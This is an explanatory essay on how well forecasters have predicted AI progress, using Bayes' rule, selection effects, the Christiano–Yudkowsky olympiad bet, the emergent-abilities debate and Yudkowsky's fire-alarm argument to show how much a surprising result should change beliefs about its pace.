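Forecasters overestimated public concern. The median AI 2025 forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, and a few respondents said more than 5 percent because they expected job losses and safety fears to become prominent. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise concludes that the year's forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

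Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less reliable data to extrapolate from. Benchmarks have years of published scores, whereas companies disclose their revenue irregularly and pollsters seldom word their questions about AI the same way. Forecasts might therefore improve more from better records of how people use AI than from more skilled forecasters.

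### Which groups did best

The results support a rough ranking of how well each group predicted AI progress, from best to worst.

| Group | Record | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Slightly too early | Weak: public statements, mostly without probabilities |
| People who follow AI closely and expect human-level machines soon | About right on one-year benchmarks, much too low on revenue | Moderate: 421 people, but one survey and one year |
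| Invited experts | Too slow | Moderate: the 2022 tournament and early LEAP results |
| Superforecasters | Slowest of the specialists in 2022, close to the experts now | Moderate for 2022, weak since then |
| General public | Slowest | Fairly strong: lower than experts on 71 percent of LEAP questions |

Company leaders' first place is the least secure ranking. They did not answer the same questions as the other groups, so Todd had to compare their public remarks with other people's numbers. Graders who choose different remarks can reach a different result, and most of the leaders' well-known predictions that have come due were too early. If they expected a development in six months and it took six to 18, it may have taken up to three times as long as predicted, which counts as a small error only because other groups were wrong by years.

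The public's last place is the best-supported part of the ranking, because thousands of answers are consistent with it. Experts gave almost four times as much support as the public did to the prediction that FrontierMath would be nearly saturated by 2030, and the public has predicted slower progress on most other subjects too.

It is less certain whether experts or superforecasters are the better forecasters. The experts' lead in 2022 comes from four closely related questions, and across all 38 questions the two groups were equally accurate. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected an eight-hour time horizon to arrive two years earlier than the experts did, and AGI three years earlier. The AI researchers in the large surveys are hard to rank because their forecasts were unbiased on the 2016 milestones but decades too late on mathematics.

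Participants' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so it is also of little help in deciding whom to believe on long-term risks. The next large set of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

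## What surprise at a new capability says about the pace of progress

AI has surprised most people who have made forecasts about it since 2021, usually by doing better than they expected. Many of them concluded that progress had sped up. They may have been right, but a result can also surprise people because the task was easier than it looked, or because they heard about one success and none of the related failures.

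A surprise here means a result to which a person had given a low probability. Feeling surprised is a poor guide to how unlikely someone had thought a result was. In April 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened a paper about 25 AI agents who held a Valentine's Day party in a world like the computer game The Sims, and he felt himself take more seriously the idea that people live in a simulation too. Then he realized that a year earlier he would have put a very high probability on seeing such agents. In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he counts his reaction as a mistake because he had learned almost nothing new. Someone who reads about a new model every week can just as easily make the opposite mistake and feel nothing at a result she had given a one in fifty chance.

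### How far a surprise should change a belief

Suppose someone wonders whether AI progress is fast or ordinary, and then sees a new result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in light of evidence, uses the likelihood ratio, here the chance of the result under fast progress divided by its chance under ordinary progress:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

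A 20 percent belief in fast progress means odds of 1 to 4. If the result is four times as probable under fast progress as it would be otherwise, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50 percent.

A surprising result should change a belief about the pace of progress only if it was more likely under one pace than the other. If it had a 1 percent chance under either pace, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. For example, a company might spend a fortune on a task that every other laboratory had ignored, and its success would surprise people mainly because nobody had expected anyone to try.

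Gates thought his biology challenge would keep OpenAI busy for two or three years, and it took months. He never said how sure he was, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose he gave 20 percent to fast progress, under which such a challenge takes six months on average, and 80 percent to ordinary progress, under which it takes 30. Suppose also that a model that has not yet passed is as likely to pass next month as in any later month. The chance of a pass within t months is then

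1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average wait. For four months, this gives 48.7 percent if progress is fast and 12.5 percent if it is ordinary. The likelihood ratio is 3.9, and Gates's belief in fast progress should rise from 20 percent to about 49.

The accounts of the evening disagree about the dates, but this makes little difference to the result. He would end at 51 percent after a three-month wait and at 47 percent after a six-month wait. His starting belief matters far more. Someone who began at 5 percent would end at 17, and someone who began at 50 would end at 80. These two people could watch the same demonstration, agree on how strong the evidence was, and still hold opposite views on whether AI was improving fast.

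This calculation assumes that Gates was right about how hard the exam was. Suppose he had also considered the possibility that progress was ordinary but the exam was easier for a language model than it looked, and had moved 20 percentage points of his belief to it.

| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of a pass within four months | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 20% | 48.7% | 36% |
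| Ordinary progress, exam as hard as it looked | 60% | 12.5% | 28% |
| Ordinary progress, exam easier than it looked | 20% | 48.7% | 36% |

His belief in fast progress now rises only to 36 percent. The result is equally probable whether the exam was easy or progress was fast, so he can't use it to choose between the two explanations. He should become more confident of both, and half of what he took as evidence about AI may instead be evidence that biology exams are easy. Even GPT-3.5 scored a 4, which gives this some support.

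A second exam could help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose Gates had also set an exam in another subject at the same time, with no reason to think it was easier than it looked. His confidence in fast progress should rise from 36 percent to 69 percent if OpenAI passed that exam within four months too, and fall to 25 percent, only a little above where he started, if it didn't. GPT-4 actually did badly on both English exams.

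A surprising result may be wrong. Before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled, the AI Futures Project's model gave such a speed-up a probability of less than 4 percent. Suppose METR had an 80 percent chance of reporting a speed-up if there was one, and a 5 percent chance if there wasn't. Someone who began at 4 percent should then raise their estimate to 40 percent, which still leaves an error by METR more likely than not. Someone who trusts METR's methods more should raise it further.

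### Which surprises people hear about

OpenAI went back to Gates when it had a success to show. This was less likely to mislead him than his readers, because he had set the challenge himself and would have noticed if nobody came back. If OpenAI had needed three years, Gates would probably not have written about the exam in March 2023, and most of his readers would never have heard of it.

Suppose five people each set OpenAI a challenge of this kind, and the public hears only that one of the challenges was met within four months. If the five are independent, the chance of at least one success is 96 percent under fast progress and 49 percent under ordinary progress. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.9 for a single challenge to 2, and a reader who began with a 20 percent credence in fast progress should move to 33 percent. With twenty challenges, at least one success is very likely at either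 pace, and the reader should move to only 21 percent. The public could hear the same story whether there were one, five or twenty challenges, so readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how much to update.

People also report unexpectedly fast progress more readily than unexpectedly slow progress. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI has consistently surprised experts for more than a decade. They cite results that beat forecasts on two benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, the milestones that ChatGPT reached within months of an expert survey, and two more benchmarks in late 2024. These results are real. But although Asterisk judged the 2016 survey of AI researchers "just right" overall, language and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Reporters called ChatGPT "mind-blowing" in 2023, but few wrote that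 they were shocked AI still could not fold laundry. The AI 2025 survey showed that the later record is also mixed.

Yudkowsky describes a further kind of selection in his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Nobody knows exactly how much intelligence a task requires, so some tasks turn out to be far easier to automate than people supposed, and AI will tend to do those first. The first impressive feats are therefore likely to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. He argues that people learned a little about progress in AI from Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, and a good deal about chess, which turned out not to need general methods.

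By this argument, Gates should have thought it more than 20 percent likely that his exam was easy, because it was one of the first such exams that a model aced. If he had put that probability at 40 percent, and the probability of ordinary progress with a hard exam also at 40 percent, his belief in fast progress would have risen only from 20 percent to 28 percent.

Observers can correct for this by looking at how the machine won, since the win alone doesn't show whether its methods were general. Yudkowsky was more impressed when AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the best players of the board game Go, because its designers had used fairly general learning methods.

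### What forecasters should expect to learn

A forecaster who changes her mind sensibly can't expect new evidence to raise her belief on average. If she expected that, she should already have raised it. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and it follows from the laws of probability:

belief now = the average of the possible later beliefs, each weighted by its probability

In the first version of Gates's example, OpenAI has about a 20 percent chance of passing within four months, which would raise his belief in fast progress to 49 percent. If it doesn't pass, his belief falls to 13 percent. His belief will probably fall, but the possible rise is large enough to offset this, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the 20 percent he started with.

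Carlsmith writes that the rule also means nobody should think there is more than a 50 percent chance that their probability for something will ever double, or more than a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold. He applies this to his own mistake. In 2021 he published a 5 percent estimate that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He also gave a 65 percent chance that people would build the advanced systems in question by then, which implied a risk of about 8 percent if they did. But when he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be far more worried than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

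His essay is about danger, but the same error affects beliefs about pace. Suppose a manager gives a 10 percent chance that AI will do most of her department's work by 2030. She also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that next year's model will be much better, and she knows that she would then raise her estimate to 50 percent. Otherwise she would keep it at 10. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. She says 10 because next year's model does not feel real to her yet. When it arrives and is much better, as she expected, she will still say she is surprised.

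But a belief can keep rising without being a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so you put your risk of death at 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign one mile ahead that says so. There is therefore an 80 percent chance that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10 percent, and that increase would be both predictable and correct. But if your estimate is 50 percent after you see no sign, you either learned something else on the way or had not believed your original estimates.

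Economists have tried to detect such errors from the beliefs alone, without judging how strong the evidence was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares a belief's movement, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the fall in its uncertainty, where a belief p has uncertainty p(1 − p). For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the two must be equal on average. A person who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is therefore probably overreacting.

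One of their examples is a politician who wins if he reaches the election without a gaffe. Suppose he has three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe in each. An observer starts by giving him a 12.5 percent chance of winning and, if he makes no gaffe, moves to 25, 50 and then 100 percent. She is right to raise her estimate each time, but three raises in a row happen in only one campaign in eight. Across possible campaigns, her average movement is 0.109, equal to her initial uncertainty.

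When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that forecasts moved 20 percent more than they should have. AI forecasters have more often revised too little, making small corrections that all pointed the same way, and the test is poor at detecting that. A forecaster who goes from 10 percent to certainty in nine equal steps has a total movement of 9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Her uncertainty falls from 0.09 to zero, so the two quantities match and she passes the test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend different tests for steady drift.

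Counting the surprises is a better way to detect a drift. A good forecaster's median should be too low about half the time, so the probability of five results in a row above it is 1 in 32 if they are independent. If that happens, she is probably underestimating the pace and should raise her next forecasts by more than the latest result alone would justify. The count has to include all her forecasts, or it will be as misleading as a list of famous surprises.

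Steinhardt, for example, successfully corrected his forecasts after he and the forecasters he commissioned had underestimated progress. When he graded his own forecasts for 2023 in *AI forecasting two years in*, one result was at the 41st percentile of his range, slightly below his median, and the other was at the 66th, slightly above it.

### Several surprises with one cause

Ajeya Cotra argued in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023) that experts had been surprised, and that the media had not invented the shock at ChatGPT. Her best evidence was Steinhardt's forecasting contest. Forecasters expected a model to score 13 percent on the MATH benchmark and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but a model scored 50 percent.

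The timing makes this surprise harder to interpret. Google researchers published that score on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7 percent, and the best unpublished one was reportedly about 20. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecasts would have been slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in a few large steps, how accurate a forecast looks can depend on the exact day it is judged.

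The forecasters may also have been surprised partly because the exam was easier than it looked, as Gates may have been. A reader of Cotra's essay downloaded the MATH questions and found that many, perhaps most, needed only routine calculation. The benchmark's creators had reported that university students scored between 40 and 90 percent, which made it sound very hard, but those students had one hour for 20 problems and no calculator.

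Cotra also found that many separate errors likely had one cause, which was underestimating how much companies would spend on training. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who underestimate this spending will also underestimate AI scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

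Surprises that share a cause should not be counted separately. Suppose AI beats the forecasts on five benchmarks, and each result is four times as probable if progress is fast as it is if progress is slow. If the five results are independent, the ratios multiply to 4^5, or about 1,000 to 1. If all five scores rose because companies spent more than anyone had expected, forecasters could already infer the spending from the first result, so the other four add very little evidence and the combined ratio stays close to 4.

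The two benchmarks from late 2024 in Grey and Segerie's list are an example. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, in the same month as its jump on FrontierMath. The tests are very different, so the two records are good evidence that o3's training had improved it in more than one field. But because one model set both, they are much weaker evidence that several parts of AI research had sped up independently.

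### The olympiad forecasts

One surprising result can do little to settle a larger argument, as the bet that Christiano lost to Yudkowsky shows. Yudkowsky expected AI to develop more abruptly, while Christiano expected steadier progress. In 2021 they looked for a prediction they could check while the answer still mattered, and chose whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

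In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The likelihood ratio is 16 to 8, or 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67 percent and Christiano's 33. Christiano called this "1 bit of epistemic credit", because one bit corresponds to a doubling of the odds. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or only about an eighth of a bit. The result does little to separate their views because it surprised both men, and even Yudkowsky had put the odds against it at about five to one.

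Even a ratio of 2 to 1 may be too high. One commenter said he would shift the ratio only to about 1.05, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed. He had wanted to test two theories of AI, but they had ended up comparing a few hours' thought about olympiad problems. He had also written beforehand that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

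People also disagreed here about how hard the task was. A former olympiad medallist, who had since served on the jury of a harder contest, pointed out that a program can solve most olympiad geometry problems by brute calculation, and that in a lucky year this could bring it close to a gold medal without any deep reasoning. Christiano accepted that such years exist, and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4 percent.

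*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Its model was a general language model that read the official problems, had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. This makes it much less plausible that brute calculation explains the result. But both companies' models failed on the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's more confident forecast held that year.

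The best thing he did was say beforehand how he would change his mind. If an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40. That moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating gold as twice as likely if transformative AI comes by 2040 as if it doesn't. Given an 8 percent chance of gold, conservation of expected evidence implies that his probability should have fallen to 23.7 percent if no AI had won. Because he wrote the number down in 2022, readers know he didn't adjust it in 2025.

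### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

Some of the most surprising results occur when a model does something that slightly smaller models could not do at all. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps reflect sudden changes in the models' abilities or result from how those abilities are scored.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that as language models get larger, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues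 listed dozens of abilities they called "emergent" because smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

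| Chance of getting each symbol right | Score for fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model whose accuracy on each part of an answer rises steadily from 50 to 70 percent seems to be learning nothing, while one that goes from 80 to 95 percent seems to have had a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

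Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. A practical reply is that people usually want the whole answer to be correct, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. An accountant is therefore right to regard the jump from 11 to 60 percent as the moment the tool became useful, but the jump doesn't show that research had sped up.

Later work suggests that some jumps remain under scoring rules that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. Even with partial credit, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a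 way to predict some jumps. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict whether a model with up to four times the computing power would have the ability without such training.

Much of this dispute does not matter for judging the pace of progress. Both sides accept that prediction error can fall smoothly while a score jumps. Even a real threshold in ability is compatible with an unchanged pace of research, just as water on a steady flame can suddenly start to boil.

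Some of the surprise at o3's ARC-AGI score came from the scoring method and the choice of models to compare, but the improvement was still large. Grey and Segerie describe scores rising from 0 to 5 percent over four years, then jumping to 87.5 percent. But the 5 percent belonged to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1-preview had scored about 20 percent three months before o3. OpenAI also let o3 use an enormous amount of computing power per puzzle to get its highest score. And the test is all-or-nothing, since a model must fill in every cell of a coloured grid correctly. If a grid had 100 cells and mistakes were independent, a rise from 97 to 99.87 percent accuracy per cell would account for the whole jump. Mistakes are surely not independent, because a model that works out the pattern gets nearly every cell right. But even if they were, the error rate per cell would have fallen to less than a twentieth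 of what it had been.

### Waiting for a sign that everyone accepts

Yudkowsky's essay argues that no result before AGI itself will remove all doubt about fast AI progress, although people sometimes say they will take it seriously once they see such a result. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that they can leave without embarrassment. He argues that signs of AGI will be like the smoke, and someone will always be able to say that the latest feat was easier than it looked.

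He also warns against reading much into experts' sense that a goal is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People who don't know how to do something feel much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. If so, even a leading researcher may be surprised only because she had relied on that feeling.

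In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Grace doubts that fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment. She argues that groups can respond to a growing danger without an alarm, because the evidence gets stronger or because a few people speak up first.

The olympiad result is a fair test of both positions. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* says a gold medal there could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that it meant human-level reasoning was close. They had not, and when the medal came they argued about what it meant, as Yudkowsky predicted. But he also expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep dismissing the idea that AGI was near until the very end, and several of them now publicly predict it within a few years. No single event persuaded them all, which fits Grace's account better.

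The most useful part of Yudkowsky's essay may be a question he put to a panel of well-known researchers who had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named something. An answer can be proved wrong by a known date, which makes the question hard but also makes a later surprise informative.

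### How to read your own surprise

The following steps take a few minutes and need only rough numbers.

1. Find what you predicted before the result. If you never wrote anything down, treat your surprise as weak evidence, because memory adjusts to what happened. Write down a forecast for the next result now.
2. Estimate how probable the result was if progress is fast, if it is ordinary, and if the task was simply easier than you thought. Look at how the system did it before you decide how much weight the last possibility deserves.
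3. Ask how many attempts there were and who chose to tell you about this one. If you can't find out, move the likelihood ratio towards 1.
4. Check whether the jump remains when the scoring gives partial credit, and whether you skipped any models in between.
5. Look for a cause that this surprise shares with earlier ones, such as the same model or the same rise in spending. Count that cause once.
6. Multiply your old odds by the ratio, and compare the answer with what you feel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. You are therefore likely to make too much of one striking demonstration, and too little of a long run of independent results that all beat your forecasts.
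7. Choose a second task on which fast progress and an easy first task would lead to different results, and write down how each outcome would change your mind.
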